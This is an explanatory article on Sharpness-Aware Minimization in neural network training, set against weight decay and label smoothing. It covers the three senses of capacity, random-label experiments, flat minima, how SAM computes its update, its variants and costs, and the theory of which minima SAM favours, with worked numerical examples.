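# Sharpness-Aware Minimization compared with weight decay and label smoothing: generalisation and the capacity to fit data

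## What do generalisation, capacity and flatness mean?

Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) trains a neural network by searching for weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that give low error on the training data and still do so after any small change to them. Ordinary training minimises the error only at the weights themselves. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to make networks more accurate on data outside the training set. Two other widely used techniques, weight decay and label smoothing, have the same purpose. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every training step. Label smoothing trains a classifier on targets that give the labelled class slightly less than full probability and share the rest among all the classes.

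"Capacity" has at least three meanings in the literature on SAM, weight decay and label smoothing. A common view is that weight decay and label smoothing work by reducing a network's capacity, so that it fits the training data less closely, while SAM improves accuracy without limiting what the network can fit. Whether this is true depends heavily on which meaning of "capacity" is used.

### Training loss, test error and the gap between them

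A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class. A loss function ℓ scores how badly those probabilities match the correct label y. The training loss is the average score over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where w stands for all the weights together. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

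A network in use should have a low expected loss on new examples from the same source as its training data. Researchers can't compute this loss exactly, so they hold back a test set and report the test error, the share of test examples that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network performs well, since a network that guesses at random has no gap. Most experiments on these questions use the image collections CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

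Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so the examples do not determine the weights. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). On the new input (1, 0), these three models predict 1, 2 and 5. All three have zero training loss, so we cannot use training loss to choose between them.

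*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) covers the general linear case. SGD that starts from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector), because each step only adds a multiple of a training input. In the toy example, that fit is (1, 1). A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called an implicit bias. However, a small norm is only a rough guide to how well a solution generalises. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues fitted the training labels exactly with a kernel model, which is linear in a transformed version of the input. Preprocessing the images raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

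### Three senses of capacity

Representational capacity is the set of functions that an architecture can express with some setting of its weights. A proof or an explicit construction can establish it without training a network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct examples with d input numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order. It then sets the thresholds of n hidden units so that the first point on the line activates one unit, the next point two, and so on. Finally, it sets the n output weights one at a time, each fitting one more point without changing the outputs for the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images at the size that Zhang and colleagues used, this comes to 102,352 weights, and the networks they trained on those images had between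 1.2 and 1.7 million. The proof covers only this design, but it makes it seem unlikely that practical networks are too small to store their training labels.

SAM, weight decay and label smoothing do not change the architecture, so none of them reduces capacity in this strict sense. Weight decay is a borderline case, because penalising the size of the weights has much the same effect as confining them to a ball around zero.

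Effective capacity is the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach in practice. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define it formally as

EC(A) = {h : there is a dataset D such that h ∈ A(D)},

where A includes both the model and the way of training it, down to the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A new optimiser or an extra penalty makes a new A, and possibly a smaller set. The usual test is to train on random labels and see whether the procedure still reaches zero training error.

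The remaining sense is how much a trained network retains about single examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this with a memorisation score. An example's score is the probability that a network trained on the full dataset predicts the label the dataset gives that example, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the network can learn to label it from the other cat photographs. A mislabelled photograph can score near 1. Leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it.

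About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than average. Feldman had proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorisation helps because many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and a network that has seen one instance of a rare kind can do well on that kind only by remembering the instance. In small experiments with a rare handwritten digit, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly reports that every highly memorised example occurred exactly once in the training set. A method that suppresses memorisation may therefore discard useful information as well as noise.

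A network with high effective capacity does not necessarily memorise much of its training data. Networks can fit MNIST even with added noise, but Feldman and Zhang found that few of the original digits have high memorisation scores. They attribute this to MNIST having many examples with little variety.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a class drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the images, networks and training settings the same. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the networks could learn nothing that would help them classify new images, but they still fitted the training data. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy. A small AlexNet, an older convolutional design, reached 99.82%, and a plain network with one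 hidden layer reached 99.34%. Test accuracy was about 10%, the same as random guessing.

The same small Inception, trained on the true labels without regularisers, also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and 85.75% on the test data. Changing only the labels widened the generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, right or wrong, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

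These results undercut any explanation that networks generalise because they cannot fit noise. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure, captures how well a family of models can fit random ±1 labels. If the family can fit them perfectly, its complexity is at the maximum, and the resulting guarantee places no useful limit on test error.

Most of these runs used no explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues also reported some that used weight decay or dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's units at each step.

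| Data with random labels | Network | Regularisers | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small Inception | none | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | small Inception | weight decay | perfect fit |
| CIFAR-10 | small AlexNet | none | 99.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | small AlexNet | weight decay | failed to converge |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | none | 95.20% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | weight decay | 87.81% |
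| ImageNet | Inception V3 | weight decay and dropout | 91.18% |

The exact ImageNet figures are not very informative, because Zhang and colleagues did not retune any settings for the random labels. The result for AlexNet with weight decay matters more, because it contradicts their abstract's description of the fitting of random labels as "qualitatively unaffected by explicit regularization". Weight decay can reduce effective capacity, depending on the network, the data and presumably the strength of the penalty.

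The results on true labels are similarly mixed. On ImageNet without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), weight decay lowered training accuracy from 99.53% to 90.60% and raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 67.18%. The network fitted the training data less closely and generalised better, as textbooks would predict. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception fitted all its training data with or without weight decay. Adding weight decay raised test accuracy by about 0.3 points without random cropping of the images and lowered it by about as much with cropping. Using all the regularisers together, including augmentation, brought ImageNet test accuracy to 77.84%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

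Arpit and colleagues examined the regularisers more closely, training a separate small convolutional network for every combination of regulariser, strength and dataset (CIFAR-10 with either real or random labels). They compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on real ones. They considered a regulariser ideal if it lowered accuracy on the random labels without changing accuracy on the real ones. Dropout came closest, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes. Weight decay, which they tried at a wide range of strengths, was less selective.

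They also found that networks learn some things before others. When some of the labels were wrong, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. So early in training, the network learns patterns that many examples share.

Arpit and colleagues argued from the regulariser results that networks do not need brute-force memorisation to learn real data. Feldman and Zhang object that this conflates two senses of "memorisation". In the 2017 experiments, the word meant fitting the entire randomly labelled dataset, which is a matter of effective capacity. Even the regularised networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels, and they fitted the true training data almost perfectly. The experiments therefore do not show whether a network can learn real data without memorising its rare examples. The objection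 seems right, and the two senses are just as easy to confuse when discussing SAM.

### What has been learned since

This result is much less surprising now. A forum retrospective written about ten years later, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, acknowledges that its title exaggerates. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. One line of work describes double descent, in which a network's test error can fall as the network grows, rise around the size at which it just manages to fit the training set, and then fall again. Interpolation, which means fitting every training example including the noisy ones, is not necessarily incompatible with generalisation.

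Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that the random-label results never called for new theory. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, also fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalise reasonably. So does a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term: it fits simple data with a simple curve, and fits pure noise if noise is all there is. Wilson's formal argument rests on bounds of the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

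error on new data ≤ training error + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ],

where h is the function that training arrives at, P(h) is the weight that a prior gave to h before anyone saw the data, and Δ is the range of the error measure. The number of other functions that the network could have expressed does not appear. A simple function, one that compresses to a small file, can have a high P(h) even inside an enormous family. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that used this approach to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

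Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which rule functions out, from soft biases, which only favour some functions over others. These terms describe the contrast between SAM and the other two methods better, but they also make it look less certain. Wilson counts regularisation among the ways to create a soft bias, so a penalty on the weights may favour some functions without ruling any out, much as SAM is supposed to do.

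### Sharpness, the Hessian and flat minima

If a network has a single weight, its training loss can be plotted as a curve against that weight. Suppose the curve has two valleys, one narrow and one broad, and the loss is zero at the bottom of each. The network fits the training data perfectly at either point, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss steeply in the narrow valley and hardly changes it in the broad one. The second derivative of the curve measures this difference. If it equals c at the bottom of a valley, a small step of size r from there raises the loss by about ½cr². A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 when c = 100 and by about 0.005 when c = 1.

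A real network has millions of weights, and the Hessian takes the place of the single second derivative. It is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights move a small fixed distance ρ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, write it as

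s(w) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w).

Sharpness is the largest increase in loss that can result from moving the weights a distance of at most ρ. At a minimum, and for small ρ, it is about ½ρ²λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. A flat minimum is a low-loss setting of the weights where sharpness is small.

The two-weight example has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², whose Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The loss curves upwards when both weights grow together and stays level when one grows and the other shrinks by the same amount. The eigenvalues are the same at (1, 1) and (5, −3), so flatness does not indicate which fit is better. Zhang and colleagues note that this holds for linear models in general. In deep networks, however, curvature differs between minima.

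The idea that flat minima generalise well dates from the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights must be specified precisely at a sharp minimum but only roughly at a flat one. A network at a flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and in that sense is simpler. Their algorithm searched for the largest box around the weights within which the error stayed tolerable, and it beat weight decay at predicting the German stock index. Flatness was first used as a measure of low complexity, which gives some reason to doubt the claim that a method for finding flat minima leaves capacity unchanged.

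Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea. They trained six networks both with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was nearly the same, but test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six. For a deep network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the dataset, it was 57.81% with large batches and 63.08% with small ones. They call this difference between batch sizes the "generalization gap", which is not the term's usual meaning. On their sharpness measure, the large-batch solution for that network scored about 422 and the small-batch one about 13. This was a correlation, and batch size turned out not to be decisive. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) looked at how to close the gap, and *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports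 a finding that the gap came from too few weight updates and disappears with enough of them.

Foret and colleagues turned the correlation between flatness and generalisation into a training objective, although sharpness has known defects as a measure. For example, rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's outputs. Their ImageNet runs already used label smoothing of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, so SAM was added to the two methods it is contrasted with here. None of the three changes the architecture, so the claim that only SAM preserves capacity has to be judged by what the network can still learn through training and how much it retains about individual examples.

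## How does Sharpness-Aware Minimization compute a training step?

The highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights equals the training loss plus the sharpness, so minimising it lowers the sum of the two. Foret and colleagues build SAM on this identity. Instead of L(w), they minimise

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where ε is a perturbation, a shift of all the weights at once, and ‖ε‖ is its length. The inner maximisation finds the worst point near w. The outer minimisation then moves w so that even the worst point nearby has a low loss.

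SAM, as Foret and colleagues originally formulated it, includes weight decay. Their full objective has one more term, λ‖w‖², which penalises the squared size of the weights. They motivate SAM with a generalisation bound that gets worse as the weights grow relative to ρ, and the penalty comes from that bound. Their pseudocode leaves the penalty out, but their experiments apply it as ordinary weight decay, at a strength they tuned together with the learning rate before adding SAM.

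### Two approximations

Finding the exact worst point would take a separate optimisation at every training step, so Foret and colleagues approximate it. For a small perturbation,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is the gradient. Only the dot product depends on ε. The dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that value only when they point the same way. The best choice is therefore to go straight uphill for the full distance:

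ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

To minimise L(w + ε̂), one needs its gradient with respect to w. Since ε̂ itself depends on w, the chain rule gives two parts:

∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂), with both gradients of L taken at the shifted point.

The second part contains the Hessian, because ε̂ comes from the gradient and the Hessian is the gradient's rate of change. Software can compute this part without storing the whole Hessian, but it takes extra time, and Foret and colleagues drop it. What remains is an ordinary gradient, computed at a different point. For each batch of examples, the algorithm is:

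1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Compute the perturbation ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Move the weights to w + ε̂ and compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss there.
4. Return to w and update it to w − ηg′, where η is the step size.

Other optimisers can replace SGD in the last step, using g′ wherever they would have used g. Both gradients must use the same batch. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) found in *SAMPa* that SAM can do worse than the optimiser it is added to when the two gradients use different batches.

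### One step in numbers

An example loss with two weights is L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²). Its minimum is at (0, 0), and its curvature is 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. Training starts at w = (0.1, 0.5), with ρ = 0.05 and a step size of 0.05. The gradient there is (1, 0.5), with length 1.118, so the perturbation is 0.05 × (1, 0.5)/1.118, or about (0.045, 0.022).

| | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Where it computes the final gradient | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.145, 0.522) |
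| Gradient | (1, 0.5) | (1.447, 0.522) |
| New weights | (0.05, 0.475) | (0.028, 0.474) |

SAM's pull towards the minimum is 45% stronger than SGD's in the steep direction and only 4.5% stronger in the shallow one. For any quadratic loss with Hessian H,

g′ = g + ρHg/‖g‖,

so SAM multiplies the pull along a direction of curvature c by 1 + ρc/‖g‖. This is not the same as taking larger steps, which would strengthen the pull equally in every direction.

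The multiplier also depends on the length of the gradient. If the gradient in the example were ten times shorter, the multiplier would grow by a factor of about 5.5 in the steep direction and about 1.4 in the shallow one. With a fixed radius, curvature therefore has more influence on the update when gradients are small, as they are near a minimum.

Both approximations are good in this example. The loss is 0.175 at w and 0.2412 at the point SAM moves to. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give the perturbation that maximises a quadratic loss,

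ε* = (2λI − H)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that makes the length come out at ρ (it has nothing to do with the weight penalty). This formula puts the true worst point at about (0.147, 0.517), where the loss is 0.2417. The part that SAM drops from the gradient would have changed it from (1.447, 0.522) to (1.483, 0.515).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured sharpness in trained networks using one uphill step and using 100. For a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, with 1,024 examples sharing each perturbation, sharpness measured with 100 steps was up to ten times higher than with one.

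### How many examples share a perturbation?

The objective above uses the loss over all n training examples, so a single perturbation has to raise the average loss of the whole dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call this version n-SAM. The practical algorithm instead computes a perturbation from a small group of examples. They call it m-SAM, where m is the size of the group, and write its objective, up to a constant factor, as

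the average, over groups S of m examples, of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the mean loss on S at w + ε ].

In 1-SAM, every example has its own perturbation. For the same radius, smaller groups make the objective stricter, because the average of the groups' maximum losses is at least as large as the maximum of their average loss.

Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2). Both losses are most sensitive to the first weight, but in opposite directions. The average gradient is (0, 0.1), so a shared perturbation moves only the second weight. With separate perturbations, the first example shifts the weights by (ρ, 0) and the second by about (−0.98ρ, 0.20ρ), so each gradient is computed at a point chosen to raise that example's own loss. Averaging gradients over a large group can therefore hide how sensitive individual losses are to a weight.

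On a single processor, m is normally the batch size. Large training runs split each batch over several accelerators, such as GPUs. In Foret and colleagues' method, each accelerator computes a perturbation from its own share of the batch and takes the second gradient at its own shifted point. These gradients are then averaged. This reduces m to the batch size divided by the number of accelerators. Their CIFAR batches of 256 examples on 8 GPUs gave m = 32, and their ImageNet batches of 4,096 on 32 cores gave m = 128.

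Computing the perturbation over smaller groups of examples tended to produce networks that generalised better. Two laboratories with the same code and batch size can use different group sizes, and so different versions of SAM, if they have different numbers of GPUs and do not synchronise the perturbations. Very small groups are impractical because accelerators are efficient only when they process many examples at the same weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard groups of about 128 examples as a reasonable compromise.

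### The radius

SAM adds one setting to tune, the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues tried six values between 0.01 and 0.5, using a tenth of the training data for validation, and recommend 0.05 as a default. In a network with a million weights, a perturbation of that length moves a typical weight by about 0.00005. The best value was 0.01 for a dataset of house numbers, mostly 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and up to 0.2 for CIFAR-100. For one large network on CIFAR-100, test error was 19.7% with SGD, 15.4% with SAM at the default radius, and 14.6% with SAM at the tuned radius.

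Too large a radius ρ removes the benefit. In a test with 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, validation error was 15.0% with no perturbation, 4.6% at ρ = 0.1 and 17.6% at ρ = 0.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM works as well with the perturbation ρg, which shrinks with the gradient g, as with one of fixed length.

### Does a better approximation help?

Foret and colleagues found, in tests reported in their appendix, that solving the inner problem more accurately mostly did not improve SAM. It should have if SAM works by lowering the worst nearby loss.

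Researchers trained a small WideResNet (a convolutional network with wide layers) on CIFAR-10 with and without the second-order part that SAM normally leaves out of its update. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, then became less similar. Training without the second-order part gave the lower test error. The researchers could not explain this result, which comes from a single network.

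They also replaced the single uphill step with several, moving the weights back within the radius after any step that took them outside it. The figures below are averages over 20 runs.

| Uphill steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 16.72% |
| 2 | 2.76% | 16.59% |
| 3 | 2.73% | 16.62% |
| 5 | 2.77% | 16.60% |

The extra steps made no difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they reduced the error by about 0.1 points. Foret and colleagues consider this statistically significant, but it is a small gain for computing several more gradients per update. For most of training, one step reached nearly as high a loss as several. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps reached a loss about 3% higher than one step did.

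Andriushchenko and Flammarion got a similar result with ten steps, which moved the best radius ρ on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.05 without noticeably lowering the test error. They suggest that a more accurate search makes the same radius effectively larger, which would also explain why it can do slightly worse without retuning ρ.

Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, make the stronger claim that more precise approximations degrade generalisation. This is not supported by their accuracies, which were 97.3% with one, two or three steps and 97.4% with five. The sharpness of the final network did roughly double with extra steps when they measured it the same way for every run, although the margins of error were wide. It seems safer to conclude that accuracy is insensitive to how well SAM solves the inner problem, at least over this range.

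The shape of the neighbourhood and the direction of the perturbation had a larger effect on accuracy. Foret and colleagues compared the usual limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length with one that lets no single weight change by more than ρ. Under the second limit, every weight moves by exactly ρ, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The Euclidean version was more accurate on CIFAR-10, and both were more accurate than a perturbation in a random direction.

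Tiwary and Aananth tested random perturbations on a larger WideResNet with ρ = 0.05. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.5% with SGD, 96.9% with random perturbations and 97.3% with SAM. On CIFAR-100 it was 81.2%, 82.3% and 83.5%. They describe random perturbations as comparable to SAM, but the gain over SGD was only about half of SAM's, and they took the SGD and SAM results from Foret and colleagues instead of running them again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found only a marginal benefit from random perturbations. A marginal benefit is to be expected in a large network, because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient and to the few directions of high curvature. SAM needs a perturbation that increases the loss, but apparently not the one that increases it most.

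### What the 2026 revisions change

Step 4 of the algorithm, where SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, may explain why extra steps don't help. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) argues that this works because g′, starting from the original weights, points closer to the worst nearby point than g does. The paper proves a version of this for losses that are close to quadratic and curve upwards in every direction, provided the distance is large enough.

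The numerical example is consistent with them. Measured from the w₁ axis, g points at 26.6° and g′ at 19.9°, while the true worst point lies at 19.3°. Stepping against g′ is therefore almost the same as stepping away from the worst point. After several uphill steps, though, the path may have curved a lot, and the gradient at its end may be a poor estimate of the direction from the starting point to the worst point.

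XSAM explicitly searches for the direction of highest loss. Searching millions of dimensions would be infeasible, so it searches only the plane that contains the perturbation and the gradient at the shifted point. XSAM tries 20 to 40 directions in this plane, measures the loss at a set distance along each, and steps away from the one with the highest loss. The best angle changes slowly, so one search per epoch (a full pass through the training data) is enough. The search added between 0.2% and about 5% to SAM's training time.

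Across nine combinations of network and dataset, XSAM was 0.15 to 1.0 points more accurate than SAM. On ImageNet the gain was 0.18 points, from 77.04% to 77.22%. With four uphill steps on CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy fell from 80.93% to 80.65%, while XSAM's stayed at about 81.4%. The XSAM paper's explanation may be incomplete, however. In the same paper, an update that moves almost directly away from the point that several uphill steps reach did slightly worse than ordinary SAM.

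Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, change the length of the perturbation instead of its direction. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the amount σ by which the loss should rise, according to the linear approximation, and solves for the radius:

ρₜ = σ/‖g‖.

A small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. In the numerical example, σ = 0.056 gives a radius of 0.05 and so the same step as SAM. If the gradient were a tenth as long, the radius would be 0.5, ten times SAM's. To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues cap the radius and reduce σ to zero over the final epochs.

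The argument for LE-SAM is that SAM mostly penalises the length of the gradient, because the linear rise ρ‖g‖ dominates the loss at the shifted point for most of training. LE-SAM fixes this rise at a constant σ, which is supposed to remove it from the gradient and leave only curvature. The derivation treats the perturbation ε as constant when differentiating, but it leaves out the fact that ε · ∇L(w) still changes with w and has derivative Hε. This derivative is the extra pull in the numerical example. LE-SAM keeps it but changes its size from ρHg/‖g‖ to σHg/‖g‖². The method is better understood as an automatic schedule for the radius than as a switch from penalising gradients to penalising curvature.

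The schedule may still be a good one. LE-SAM improved on SAM's accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points for three networks on CIFAR-100, 0.7 to 0.8 points for two on ImageNet, and 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. But SAM's own accuracy also varies between studies. With ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, SAM reached 80.17% on CIFAR-100 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues and 80.93% in those of Chen and Zhou. The training settings were not identical, and this gap is more than twice XSAM's gain on that task, so improvements of a few tenths of a point should be interpreted cautiously.

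Huang and colleagues keep the total radius ρ fixed but change how it is divided among blocks of layers. In ordinary SAM, each block's share of ρ² equals its share of the squared gradient norm, so a noisy batch can shift the perturbation from one block to another. Their method sets the shares from a running average of past squared gradients and still computes two gradients per step.

### Cutting the cost

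SAM computes two gradients for every update, and the second can't be computed until the first is finished. Training therefore takes about twice as long as with SGD for the same number of updates. Foret and colleagues allowed for this in their CIFAR comparisons by training SGD for up to twice as many epochs and reporting its better score.

One way to save time is to base the perturbation on momentum, which requires no extra gradient. Momentum is a running average of past gradients that most training runs already use to smooth the updates. Becker, Altrock and Risse (2024), in *Momentum-SAM*, perturb the weights further in the direction that momentum has just moved them. They found that this raises the loss on the next batch because the previous update has usually already overshot the lowest point in that direction.

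| Method | Relative speed | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimiser | 1.00 | 81.51% | 67.0% |
| SAM | 0.52 | 84.16% | 69.1% |
| Momentum-SAM | 0.99 | 83.21% | 69.1% |

Momentum-SAM kept about two-thirds of SAM's gain on CIFAR-100 and all of it on ImageNet with this transformer. When Becker and colleagues trained it for twice as long on the ImageNet task, to match SAM's computing budget, it reached 70.1%. *EMASAM* (2026) describes a related method that perturbs the weights away from their running average and also needs only one gradient computation per step.

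Xie and colleagues compute both of SAM's gradients at the same time on two GPUs. Their method takes the uphill direction from a point near the next weights, which it can calculate before the current update is finished. This can halve the training time if communication between the GPUs is fast; in their test, communication took 7.5% of the running time. Average accuracy over five networks on CIFAR-100 was 79.22%, compared with 78.90% for SAM. The method does no less computation in total, so it doesn't save hardware or energy.

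Using SAM only at the end of training may add the least computation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM for the last few epochs. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. Each SAM epoch takes twice the computation of an SGD epoch, so five of them in a 200-epoch run add 2.5% to the total. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched to SAM at epoch 160, but LE-SAM lost much of its advantage when they started it that late, so its higher accuracy requires two gradients per step throughout training.

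## What kind of minimum does SAM find?

A model with two weights is enough to show how SAM chooses between solutions that fit the training data equally well. Its output is the product w₁w₂ and its target is 1, so the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits exactly. These pairs form a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25), which is the floor of a valley in the loss. At any point on the floor, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 along the valley and w₁² + w₂² across it, so λmax is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Moving the weights by ρ = 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about ½ρ²λmax, which is 0.010 at (1, 1) and 0.021 at (2, 0.5).

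SGD stops wherever it first reaches the floor, because the gradient is zero there. SAM's objective is lower at (1, 1) than at (2, 0.5), so among equally good fits it favours the balanced one. (This is also the fit with the shortest weight vector, so weight decay favours it too.)

This preference slightly reduces accuracy on the training example. Within a distance ρ of any fit, some points overshoot the target and others undershoot it. For balanced weights, the exact worst-case objective is lowest when the worst overshoot equals the worst undershoot, which happens at w₁w₂ = 1 − ρ²/2. The resulting training loss is only ρ⁴/8. At ρ = 0.1, the best product is 0.995 instead of 1 and the training loss is about 0.00001. At ρ = 0.5, the best product is 0.875 and the training loss is about 0.008, so a large radius does start to worsen the fit in exchange for flatness.

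Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove a more general result for small ρ in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*. If a set of weights brings SAM's worst-case loss within a small multiple of ρ² of its minimum, the training loss is also within about that multiple of ρ² of its own minimum. Conversely, at every exact minimum of the training loss, however sharp, the worst-case loss is within order ρ² of its minimum. The worst-case loss therefore distinguishes between these exact minima only when training minimises it to that accuracy.

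### Curvature in trained networks

Foret and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM. They left out batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret. They estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues because the full matrix is too large to compute.

| | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
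| Largest eigenvalue, λmax, at the end of training | about 24 | about 1.0 |
| λmax divided by the fifth-largest eigenvalue | up to 11.4 | up to 2.6 |

If the loss were exactly quadratic, moving these weights by 0.05 in the steepest direction would raise the loss by 0.03 without SAM and by about 0.001 with SAM. The second row of the table indicates that SAM also made the largest eigenvalues more equal. A method that always pushes down the largest eigenvalue should have this effect, because once the largest has fallen to the level of the next, the method has to lower both. These figures come from one architecture and dataset, but SAM also gave lower curvature in other experiments described below.

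### Which sharpness does SAM lower?

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure how much the loss rises at a distance ρ from the weights. Near a minimum, each depends on a different feature of the Hessian, so minimising each one exactly would favour different minima.

| Direction in which the loss is measured | Quantity that exact minimisation makes small |
|---|---|
| Worst direction | largest eigenvalue, λmax |
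| Direction of the gradient | smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average over random directions | sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) |

Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 5 and 0.1 in its two curved directions, and another has 4 and 4. The second is flatter by the worst-direction measure, because its largest curvature is 4 rather than 5. The first is flatter by the gradient-direction measure, which compares the smallest curvatures (0.1 and 4), and by the average measure, which compares the sums (5.1 and 8). The two-weight model can't distinguish the three measures, because it has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

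SAM's first approximation replaces the worst direction with the direction of the gradient. Minimising the resulting loss exactly would change which minimum is preferred. Very close to a minimum, the gradient may point along any of the curved directions, depending on where the weights are. An optimiser could therefore keep this loss low by stopping beside the minimum, at a point where the gradient points along the least curved of these directions.

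The second approximation, which drops part of the derivative, happens to undo this. Wen and colleagues prove that the resulting update turns the gradient towards the steepest direction, so that the two coincide, as SAM assumes. SAM with a single perturbation for the whole training set (n-SAM) therefore lowers λmax, as its designers intended, although neither approximation would justify this on its own. Chen and Zhou similarly warn that updating the original weights with the gradient from the worst nearby point does not necessarily minimise the worst nearby loss.

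The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, SAM behaves much like ordinary gradient descent until it is within a distance of order ηρ of a set of exact fits. In the second, it moves slowly along that set in the direction that reduces λmax. The number of steps in the second phase is proportional to 1/(ηρ²), which is 4,000 when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Wen and colleagues assume that η and ρ are very small, that ρ is much smaller than η, and that the exact fits form a smooth connected surface.

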